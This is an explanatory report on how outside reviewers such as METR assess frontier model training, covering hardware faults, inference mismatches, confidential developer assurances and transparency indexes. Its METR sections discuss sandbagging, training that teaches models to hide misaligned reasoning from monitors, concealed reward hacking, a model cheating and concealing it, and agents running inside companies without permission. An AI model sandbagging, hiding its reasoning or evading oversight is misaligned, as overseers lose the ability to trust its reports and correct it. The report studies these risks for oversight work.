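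Kaplan considers pre-training loss a better guide to capability than total compute, because it reflects better algorithms and data as well as more computing. But a developer facing a limit on loss could make its loss look worse with almost no drawback, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training. The relationship between loss and capability also isn't stable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Measured capabilities have not sped up to match, and researchers don't agree on why.

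## Hardware faults and number formats: the Llama 3 run and later tests

A compute figure counts the operations a developer's chips carried out, on the assumption that the results were right, as they usually are. But when thousands of chips run for months, some break down, and a few give wrong results without any sign of trouble. Chips that work properly also round their results, in ways that depend on the number format and the software. Most of these faults and rounding differences affect only how long training takes, but some can change what a model learns or how it answers users.

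### The Llama 3 fault log

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) contains the most detailed public log of faults in training one large model. The log covers 54 days of pre-training for Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 H100 chips. The run stopped 466 times, including 47 planned stops. The table lists the causes of the other 419.

| Cause | Unexpected stops |
|---|---|
| Faulty GPUs | 148 |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 |
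| Software bugs | 54 |
| Network switches and cables | 35 |
| Unplanned machine maintenance | 32 |
| Silent data corruption | 6 |
| Everything else | 72 |

These counts add up to 419, but Meta's percentages don't match them. Meta lists faulty GPUs at 30.1%, while 148 out of 419 is 35%.

The Llama 3 run stopped unexpectedly about once every three hours. The chips work in step, so a single failure can halt the whole job. The developer then resumes from the last checkpoint, which wastes GPU-hours but has little effect on the model. Only three stops needed much human attention, and Meta still spent over 90% of the time on useful training.

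Silent data corruption is more troubling because a chip returns a wrong result without an error message, and training continues with the wrong number. Meta attributed six stops to it, but the log can include only the cases that someone noticed.

Later developers have published less about individual runs. *LLM360 K2* (2025), the report on an open model with 65 billion weights, has a smaller table of hardware failures from a 480-chip cluster, where something went wrong almost every week. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted incidents across 778,135 jobs over three months, so readers can't tell which incidents affected a particular model. Their count includes 9,582 deliberate restarts to change code or data. A reviewer might learn more from a list of those restarts than from a list of crashes, because each restart may have changed the training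 procedure.

Google has mostly published its expected fault rates and its methods for finding faults. In *Gemini* (2023), it expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two. By *Gemini 2.5* (2025), it was immediately repeating any training step with suspicious measurements and comparing checksums from each chip to find the faulty one.

### Faulty and healthy machines side by side

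Google's method works only if the corruption produces suspicious measurements, and it may not. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had rejected for silent corruption and paired each with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair trained the same model on the same data, using software that always calculates in the same order. Two healthy machines would then produce bit-for-bit identical results, so any difference must come from a fault.

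Because errors accumulate, the team measured them at three levels. It first copied the healthy machine's results to the other machine after each block of calculations, to see individual errors. It then copied only the weights after each step, to see the error in that step's gradient, which the optimiser uses to change the weights. Finally, it let the two machines train separately.

On 12 of the 15 machines, fewer than one result in 10,000 was wrong, though some wrong results were off by more than 100 times the correct value. The largest gradient error in any step was 5.1% of the size of the gradient itself. When the machines trained separately, their weights drifted apart while the training loss stayed almost identical, so someone watching only the loss would not have noticed the problem.

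On most of the faulty machines, the model's weights drifted at similar speeds, even though some machines made far more errors than others. An error therefore seems to introduce a small difference between the two models that ordinary training then widens, much as it would after a change of random seed. Fine-tuning results support this. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Mistral model on CosmosQA, a reading test. When a faulty machine changed any of the model's answers, it typically changed about 5% of them, while a new seed on a healthy machine changed 6.7%.

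Fine-tuning failed badly on one faulty machine, where the loss spiked near the end and the model scored 0% on CosmosQA, compared with 90.8% for the model from the healthy machine. Spikes on other machines came earlier, and training recovered. No developer would release a model that got every question wrong, so a reviewer has more reason to worry about damage too narrow for ordinary tests to catch. The experiments provide little evidence about such damage because they measured loss and accuracy, not, for example, whether a model still refused harmful requests.

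A real run would dilute most errors by averaging gradients from many machines, whereas in these experiments a faulty machine did all the calculations for its model. With 1,000 machines, an error from one of them shrinks a thousandfold, though an enormous wrong value could still ruin the average. On the other hand, the experiments were short, and the team's frequent checks made errors rarer by reducing the load on the chips.

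Other researchers have injected faults to find out which do the most harm. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, saw brief spikes in loss and lasting changes to the weights in models of up to 1.3 billion weights. They largely prevented the harm by recomputing the latest step whenever a detector flagged it. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that among faults that occur while the model is making its predictions, those in the calculations that determine which earlier tokens it draws on had the most lasting effects.

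### How often it happens in real training

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has measured silent corruption in its own training. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that looks for suspicious calculations during training and confirms them when the chips are idle. In 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure.

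The 54 days of the Llama 3 run used about 21 million GPU-hours. At ByteDance's rate, Meta would have had about 11 incidents instead of six, and DeepSeek-V3's training, at 2.8 million GPU-hours, would have had one or two. These estimates are rough because the chips differed and ByteDance's rate fell as it removed faulty GPUs.

Testing the chips beforehand doesn't solve the problem. Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's diagnostic tests on eight machines they knew to be faulty, and the tests caught two. This was a hard sample, because all eight had already passed ByteDance's screening. But *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that standard tests miss over 60% of ByteDance's faulty GPUs. Of the faults studied in that paper, only a quarter appeared before the chips went into service, and 40% appeared around a year afterwards, apparently because the circuits wear out.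 A developer's assurance that its chips passed their tests before a run is therefore weak evidence that they still worked correctly at the end of it.

Zheng and colleagues also describe a fault that could have affected a saved model. ByteDance caught it because it caused large spikes in the loss. When engineers ran training ten times from the same checkpoint on the same cluster, the loss spiked in six of the runs, at different steps. A software bug would normally appear at the same step each time, so they suspected the hardware and eventually confirmed a defective GPU. Checkpoints saved after such a spike may be corrupt, so the developer has to go back to a clean one.

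### Why the order of additions matters

Even a healthy chip is slightly inaccurate, because it stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Some bits hold an exponent, which sets how large or small the number can be, and others hold a fraction, which sets how finely the format can distinguish nearby numbers.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Next number above 1 | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
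| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 1.0078 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 1.00098 | about 66,000 |
| FP8 (a common version) | 4 | 3 | 1.125 | 448 |

BF16 became the usual format for training because its wide range keeps large numbers from overflowing and tiny ones from turning into zero. Lei and colleagues describe both BF16 and FP8 as now standard. FP8 saves memory and time but rounds much more coarsely.

Because of rounding, the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a program starts with 1 in BF16 and adds 0.003 twice. The first addition gives 1.003, which rounds back to 1, and the second does the same. If the program adds the two small numbers together first, it gets 1.006, which rounds up to 1.0078. In FP16, both orders give 1.0059. Real chips often keep extra digits while they add, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

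### When the model that writes is not quite the model that learns

Reinforcement learning usually involves two programs with the same weights. The sampler, which is built for speed, generates the model's answers, and the trainer calculates how probable each token was and updates the weights. With exact arithmetic, both would calculate the same probabilities, but they add numbers in different orders, so they round differently, and the differences build up over a long answer. If the sampler gave every token a probability 0.1% higher than the trainer did, their probabilities for a whole answer of 10,000 tokens would differ by a factor of about 22,000. If the errors were randomly high or low, they would mostly cancel, leaving a typical difference of about 10%.

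This matters because the update rule assumes that the model being trained generated the attempts. If a slightly different model generated them, the updates are biased. The ratio *r* in GRPO's clipping rule doesn't show this bias, because the trainer calculates both probabilities in the ratio.

One remedy is to multiply each update by the trainer's probability for the attempt divided by the sampler's, so that an attempt the sampler was twice as likely as the trainer to produce counts half as much. Correcting token by token leaves some bias, but correcting whole answers slows learning. Common versions of either correction add about 25% to the computation needed for training.

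In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead switched both programs from BF16 to FP16, which made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. They tested this on 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model could already solve 20% to 80% of the time, so a model trained with a sound method should eventually solve nearly all of them. Where the table gives a range, the two figures come from two software frameworks.

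| Format and correction | Best accuracy in training | Did training collapse? |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, no correction | 73–84% | Yes |
| BF16, token by token | 82–88% | Yes |
| BF16, whole answers | 95% | No |
| FP16 | 99% | No |

On the 2024 AIME, the FP16 run reached 39% and the best corrected BF16 run 34%. Qi and colleagues attribute this partly to a "deployment gap", because training fits the weights to the trainer's arithmetic but the deployed model uses the sampler's. We can't isolate that effect from this comparison, since the BF16 run also learned more slowly. Changing the format of an already trained model made little difference. The original small model scored 29.9% on the same competition in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in the more precise FP32. The number format therefore seems to matter mainly through its effect on RL.

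FP16 may not suit the largest models, because their numbers could exceed its range. Qi and colleagues tested nothing larger than 30 billion weights, and they expect developers to move towards formats like FP8 for efficiency. A training collapse is obvious to the developer, but a reviewer would learn more from asking how far the sampler and trainer disagreed during the run, because in these tests the disagreement grew before each collapse.

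### The same weights can give different answers

Users also get their answers from fast software of this kind. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the American AI company Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that the model always chose the most probable token. The answers should have been identical, but there were 80 different ones. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

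The cause was batch size. A server processes requests in batches, and the number of requests in a batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations to use the same order for any batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a separate speed test, the improved version took 42 seconds to do work that had taken 26. Making the sampler and trainer match exactly also let the company run RL without a correction. An ordinary run without the correction had collapsed.

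Small variations like these are mostly harmless, but a reviewer who asks each question once can't assume that the model would give the same answer again, even at temperature zero.

Larger differences between servers can make a model worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, explains three faults that had degraded Claude's answers. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, each of which needs its own software adjustments. The faults were in software and settings, not broken chips, and none involved a change to the model's weights.

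The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests from 5 August and 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. The second was a wrong setting on TPU servers, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and syntax errors into code.

The third fault came from rounding. Some parts of the TPU calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they sometimes ranked different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token could be dropped. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In August it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a separate bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools.

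Anthropic's own evaluations missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An outside reviewer could easily have missed it too. Misrouting affected less than 0.0004% of requests through Google Cloud, so someone testing Sonnet 4 there would almost certainly not have encountered it. But a reviewer on Anthropic's own service could have had a much worse experience than average, because the routing tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server.

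A reviewer therefore needs to know whether the tested system uses the same chips, number format, sampling code and settings as the one users will get. The developer can support its answer by running a fixed set of prompts on both systems and comparing the probabilities they give each token. That would be more sensitive than comparing test scores, which can stay the same while individual answers get worse.

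### What hardware records are worth to a reviewer

Crash counts and the share of time spent on useful training bear mostly on cost. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that this share was 97% for Gemini 1.0 and 93% for the larger Gemini 2.5 run, but the drop does not show that the later model is less reliable. The useful records for judging reliability are those covering the checks for silent corruption during the run, the checkpoints the developer discarded as corrupt, and the number formats and corrections used in RL.

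The evidence that hardware faults have harmed a released model is weak, and none of these studies identifies a released model whose weights were damaged by a faulty chip. That is only mildly reassuring, because 15 of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused no visible failure, and Lei and colleagues don't report how those incidents affected the finished models. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that most such errors matter about as much as a change of random seed. The evidence of harm from serving faults is much stronger, since Anthropic documented them in a product that people were using. A reviewer with time for only one hardware question should ask how the deployed system differs from the one being tested.

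## What METR asks developers in confidence

A reviewer can ask a developer about rewards, checkpoints, compute or chips, but the developer doesn't have to answer. METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, has obtained some quite detailed answers by promising to keep them secret. It mainly studies whether AI systems could cause a catastrophe by acting outside human control. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, 12 of them produced in partnership with the developer.

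### From GPT-4.5 to the assurance checklist

One of those partnerships covered GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released on 27 February 2025. The public learned little about how OpenAI had trained it. OpenAI (2025) wrote in the system card that it had scaled up pre-training and combined "new supervision techniques" with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. People outside OpenAI could not tell from this description what the new techniques rewarded.

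In August 2025, METR asked OpenAI to complete a new "assurance checklist" for GPT-5. METR took OpenAI's answers on trust, and according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), they made it more confident that its test results were not misleading. METR left the checklist's exact wording out of its public report. Sato, who commented on the report for METR, said that none of the redactions affected its conclusions. That may well be true, but readers had to take METR's word for it.

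### Why a capability score depends on training

METR's main measure of capability is the 50% time horizon. METR estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, has the model attempt it, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts 50% success. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The estimate for 80% success was about half an hour.

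These figures assume that the model was trying. If it had deliberately failed a third of the long tasks it could have done, its true success rate would be 50% at the task length where its measured rate is 33%. On a curve through METR's two points, that length is about six hours, just above the top of METR's range.

METR looked for sandbagging in 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning. Staff read 30 of them and had an AI monitor check the rest. The monitor flagged seven, all false alarms. In an earlier test, it had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. But transcripts only help detect sandbagging if the model writes down what it is doing, and training can teach a model not to. METR could not tell from the transcripts whether that had happened.

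METR also wanted to know how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months. A pessimistic projection from past growth gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, below the 20 hours METR considered the minimum for the catastrophes it was studying. The projection assumed no algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in compute. OpenAI could judge much better than METR whether either was coming.

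### The assurances for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

This time METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers and matched them to the assumptions they supported. The last column below adds what would follow if each answer were false.

| What METR assumed | What OpenAI told METR | If that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Training had not encouraged the model to hide information or mislead METR | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities | The model might have abilities that more training could restore |
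| The same | Training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Clean transcripts would be weak evidence against sandbagging |
| The model was not far better than earlier ones at sandbagging or tampering | The capabilities METR measured fitted the growth in effective compute | The model might be holding back, or the forecast might be wrong |
| The same | OpenAI had no particular reason to think GPT-5's reasoning was less monitorable than METR would assume | METR might miss more when it read the transcripts |
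| METR's results agreed with OpenAI's evidence | OpenAI knew of nothing that contradicted them, and had shared any method known to improve performance drastically | METR's score might be far too low |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy chance to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety work or let it do security-critical work without some human oversight | The model might have tampered with the evidence |
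| The assumptions behind the 20-hour limit were reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about them | The limit might be too low, and the public could not tell why |

METR did not verify any of these statements and assumed they were true.

The assurance about effective compute is the most useful check on sandbagging, because it doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. Effective compute is the computing a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of older algorithms. If new algorithms are three times as efficient, a run of 10²⁵ operations has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵. Developers can use the growth in this number to predict how much better the next model should be. METR had measured a modest improvement over GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and OpenAI said it had expected about that much. To match that expectation, a sandbagging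 model would have had to hold back by roughly the right amount.

This argument is reasonable but not very strong, since METR's range was wide enough to fit quite different predictions. METR's summary also gives neither the predicted score nor the compute figures. If OpenAI had underestimated its gains in efficiency, its prediction would have been too low, and a model that was deliberately underperforming could have matched it.

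The assurance about reasoning covers only "direct" training pressure, so it would still be true if the model had picked up a guarded style from training on its answers, or from text written by an older model. A developer can also believe such an assurance and be wrong. In 2026, for example, OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the reasoning of some later models. The summary's line on monitorability names GPT-5, not GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That may be a slip, or METR may have meant the whole family, but a reader can't be sure that OpenAI said anything about the monitorability of the model under review.

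METR had little time to follow up. It sent the checklist on 5 November and received answers to the most critical parts on 10 November. On 12 November OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the checkpoint METR was testing and said that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR shared a preliminary report with OpenAI two days later.

### How a follow-up question corrected the account of Claude Opus 4

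METR had longer to review Anthropic's first report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR began its official review on 20 August 2025 and published it on 28 October. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's models was very low but not fully negligible.

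According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic showed METR the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, samples from the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4, and the evidence it had used to decide that the model was below one of the company's danger thresholds. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research about the early checkpoint Apollo had tested.

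METR then asked Anthropic to confirm or deny a list of assumptions, with a brief explanation for each. METR published the list but could not publish the answers, or even say which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed. Several assumptions concerned training:

- Anthropic had not trained or modified the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability.
- The model had learned its chain of thought from pre-training and from RL that rewarded outcomes.
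- Anthropic had not directly trained the reasoning to be legible or to win human approval, or penalised it for mentioning deception, sandbagging or reward hacking.
- The model did not do enough computation between one written token and the next to reason about something as complex as sandbagging.
- Nobody had seen the model sandbag at any point in training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught it.

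The last item covers earlier checkpoints as well as the final one, so an honest answer would give METR some of what Apollo now wants from training-run assessments. But the answer would still be Anthropic's summary of the training history, and METR could not look for things Anthropic's monitoring had missed.

Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It later described in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, how it had dealt with such pressure.

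The correction weakened one of Anthropic's main arguments. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, so a model with bad motives would have revealed them at some point. METR replied that a model may not need to write out its reasoning to act on a simple motive, and that RL could teach it not to, especially if training had pushed it to hide misaligned reasoning. METR's review confirms that training had done this "to a limited extent".

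METR was also unconvinced by Anthropic's evidence about reward hacking. During Opus 4's training, mentions of hacking in the model's reasoning fell at the same rate as hacks in its code. Anthropic argued that if the model had been learning to conceal its hacks, the mentions would have fallen faster. METR thought it was not at all obvious what rates to expect, and both counts included only what Anthropic had caught. METR still agreed that the risk was low, mainly because Opus 4 wasn't very capable.

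METR tried to verify the checklist by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist. Interviews like this might expose a company that was misrepresenting its training, but they are much less likely to expose a mistake that everyone at the company shares. The error about Opus 4 came to light because METR asked for details, not through the interview.

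Here too, METR could not directly check Anthropic's estimates of the growth in effective compute between models. Anthropic explained how it made the estimates, and said whether Opus 4's final score on a coding benchmark matched predictions from early in RL.

### What METR asked in 2026

METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows that private answers can change a reviewer's opinion. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was probably safe partly because it resembled Opus 4.5. After hearing privately how the scale and training had changed, METR decided the differences were too large for Opus 4.5's good behaviour to provide strong assurance about Opus 4.6.

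Another answer reassured METR enough that it downgraded an objection from significant to minor. Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its RL tasks for incentives to seek power. METR learned that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, but also that people had done a basic check of those and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. METR also complained that Anthropic's argument dealt mostly with RL, when pre-training or supervised fine-tuning could also make a model misaligned. It dropped this complaint after Anthropic revised the report.

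METR's questions did not uncover Anthropic's larger error with the chain of thought, which Anthropic disclosed in April, after METR had published its review in March. METR (2026) admitted that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

METR next reviewed whole companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation very hard to shut down.

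The conclusion rested partly on facts about how the companies built and trained their models. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) says that METR considered the incentives that each company's training created. METR also had information about each model's architecture, which showed that the most capable models could not carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. A reviewer could hardly establish that from test scores. METR also had statements that the companies did not intentionally train the reasoning to look legible. Because these statements cover only intentional training, they would still be true after accidental grading of the kind that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that spring.

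In June, OpenAI updated its answers to key parts of the questionnaire from that exercise for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR needed this kind of information more than before because its test results had become hard to interpret. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, and its time horizon depended on how METR counted the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
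|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It relied mostly on the long-term trend and benchmark scores OpenAI had shared to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

METR's evaluations of Claude show the same shift. In June, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. A small amount of information from Anthropic supported the view that the model was roughly on trend. By September, METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 primarily on background trends and information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee.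 It supplemented these with a few tests of its own. In November, METR (2026) also drew on a questionnaire and an interview when it judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks whose results are easy to check.

The review of Claude Opus 5.5, also in September, was about whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's own research. METR (2026) stated that it had not assessed the model's alignment and had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic wrote in the system card's summary that the findings from external testing were consistent with its own ruling on AI research capabilities. Both statements can be true, but a reader who saw only Anthropic's might think METR had checked the ruling.

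### When good behaviour becomes harder to interpret

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour reassuring in one respect. The model's cheating and concealment were fairly obvious, and OpenAI had noticed incidents inside the company and told METR about them. METR reasoned that OpenAI would probably also have noticed something worse, and partly credited OpenAI's policy of not training against the chain of thought. METR might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

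Suppose a company's agents misbehave 50 times in one quarter and its monitors catch 80% of the cases, so staff see 40. After more training, staff see only 10. The agents may now misbehave 12 or 13 times, with the monitors still catching 80%, or they may still misbehave 50 times, with the monitors catching only 20%. To tell which happened, a reviewer would want to know what the company did with the 40 incidents. If it turned them into training examples and penalised whatever the monitors had flagged, it becomes more likely that the monitors are missing more cases. If it fixed a faulty grader that had rewarded the misbehaviour, it becomes more likely that the agents are misbehaving less.

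METR now proposes to study this directly, by analysing a developer's internal incidents and examining whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. It says a traditional evaluation before release can't settle the matter because doing so requires deep access to internal systems. The proposal is similar to Apollo's training-run assessments, though METR would start from incidents and Apollo from checkpoints and training data. METR has also continued to review Anthropic's published arguments. Its *Updates* lists reviews in October and November 2026 of two sections of the company's August risk report, one of them on misalignment.

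### What METR agrees to in return

Confidentiality agreements cover most of this work, and the terms have varied.

| Exercise | What the developer could do to METR's text |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | Review it before publication. Anthropic changed nothing |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Withhold approval |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Redact sensitive information or veto publication |
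| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redact its own private information or leave the exercise silently, but not veto the report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Withhold approval |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Review and edit METR's draft, with METR signing off on the final version |

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. Evaluators must submit their work for written approval before publishing it. Until a model is public, its outputs and anything evaluators discover by using it are confidential. After the release, METR can freely publish whatever depended only on access that everyone now has, but facts about training stay confidential. One excerpt ends most confidentiality after two years, but not for trade secrets, which would probably include many training details.

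METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and that METR changed none of its conclusions as a result. But it also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on private information, so the public should not rely on the arrangement as robust oversight. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it never meant to claim it had audited anything.

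The terms for the Frontier Risk Report were better in one way, since no company could veto it. But any company could have left without explanation before it approved the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether the four named companies were the only ones that took part at the start. METR also admits that it was slow to object to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR needs good relations with the companies to do this work, and one reader commented that it needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation.

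METR accepts these terms for mostly practical reasons. Developers will share technical details only if those details stay confidential, and METR considers it reasonable for them to check a report for accidental leaks. It would rather find out now what a good review looks like than wait for a formal system. It takes no payment, although companies give it free use of their models. The terms have not kept METR from criticising developers. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it wrote that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

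On the whole, the confidential arrangement seems worthwhile. Without it, METR would not have asked Anthropic about the chain of thought, and the mistaken answer might have gone uncorrected. The drawback is that everyone else can learn METR's opinion but seldom the training facts behind it.

### Two other standards

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels for how far people can rely on an audit. They range from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. METR's reviews of single models would come near the bottom of this scale, because they are short and take the developer's answers about training largely on trust. The Frontier Risk Report covered more companies and more subjects, but on training it still relied on the companies' word. The Opus 4 correction suggests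 that reviewers need some verification even when they have no reason to suspect deception.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) hardly covers training. It recommends that evaluators report what claim they are testing, which tools the model had, how much computing power it could use, and how they checked for cheating, sandbagging and leaked test questions. These recommendations are sensible, and the Sol results show why the checks for cheating matter. But for leaks, it advises evaluators to write new questions and see whether the model can recite details of old ones. OpenAI could run a far better test by searching its training data for the questions and reporting the result.

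OpenAI wrote the playbook for people who run tests, but the playbook defines an "assessment" more broadly, as a judgement that can also draw on documents and interviews. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to its models' reasoning since GPT-5. An evaluator who follows the playbook and reads that reasoning still needs to know whether training put pressure on the reasoning. METR's checklist includes that question, and a sample of what the graders received would let METR check the answer.

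## What developers publish and what the law makes them file

METR can sign a confidentiality agreement, but most reviewers have to work with what a developer publishes. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of weights (175 billion), the amount of training text (300 billion tokens), the learning rates and the compute (about 3.1 × 10²³ operations). But in its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to describe the architecture, size, hardware, compute, dataset or training method, citing competition and the safety implications of such large models.

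The report did confirm that GPT-4 was trained to predict the next token and then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It also showed that OpenAI had predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, but it did not disclose how much compute GPT-4 used. OpenAI planned to give further details to outsiders who could advise it on how much to publish, so it already treated sharing in confidence as a separate question from publication.

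Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, said in October 2023 that developers were becoming less transparent. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gave OpenAI as an example. He and his colleagues had just started to score companies on transparency.

### How the Transparency Index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scores developers of foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many uses. It awards one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, compute and training methods, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern how people use it.

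The team contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six more from public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then object or disclose more, and their scores rose by almost ten points on average. A score therefore partly measures how much effort a company put into the exercise. Anthropic, for example, didn't submit a report in 2025.

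The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. That probably overstates how much companies stopped disclosing, because the researchers had changed the questions. Fifty-five indicators were new, only nine stayed the same, and several of the rest became stricter. The set of companies also changed. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ operations but gave no such figure in 2025. IBM and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, raised their scores despite the harder questions.

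IBM scored 95 on Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The project's website lists the December 2025 edition as its newest.

### What companies disclosed about compute and training

Nine indicators deal with compute. They cover the amount used in the final run and in development, the training time, the chips, who owned them, how the company divided its compute between teams, the energy and water used, and the carbon emitted.

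| Company | Compute indicators met, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 4 |
| AI21 Labs, Meta | 2 |
| Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI | 1 |
| Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI | 0 |

The companies with one point got it for disclosing that they had trained on their own cluster. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used in the final run. DeepSeek got no point for that, although it published GPU-hours and token counts from which an outsider can calculate it. The index therefore scores developers a little too low when they publish the inputs to a figure but not the figure itself. This doesn't apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, which published neither for the models scored. Wan and colleagues also point out that developers disclose the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most.

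Three more indicators cover training methods: the stages, the objective of each stage, and code that outsiders can use to train the model. About half of the companies disclosed their stages and objectives, fewer than in earlier editions. Only IBM released the code. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI's o3 zero on all three. When asked about stages, OpenAI had answered that it increased the training compute for reinforcement learning (RL) by another order of magnitude. The scorers found no substance in this answer, but it arguably deserved some credit, because a reviewer who knows that a developer used ten times as much compute for RL has a reason to look harder for reward hacking.

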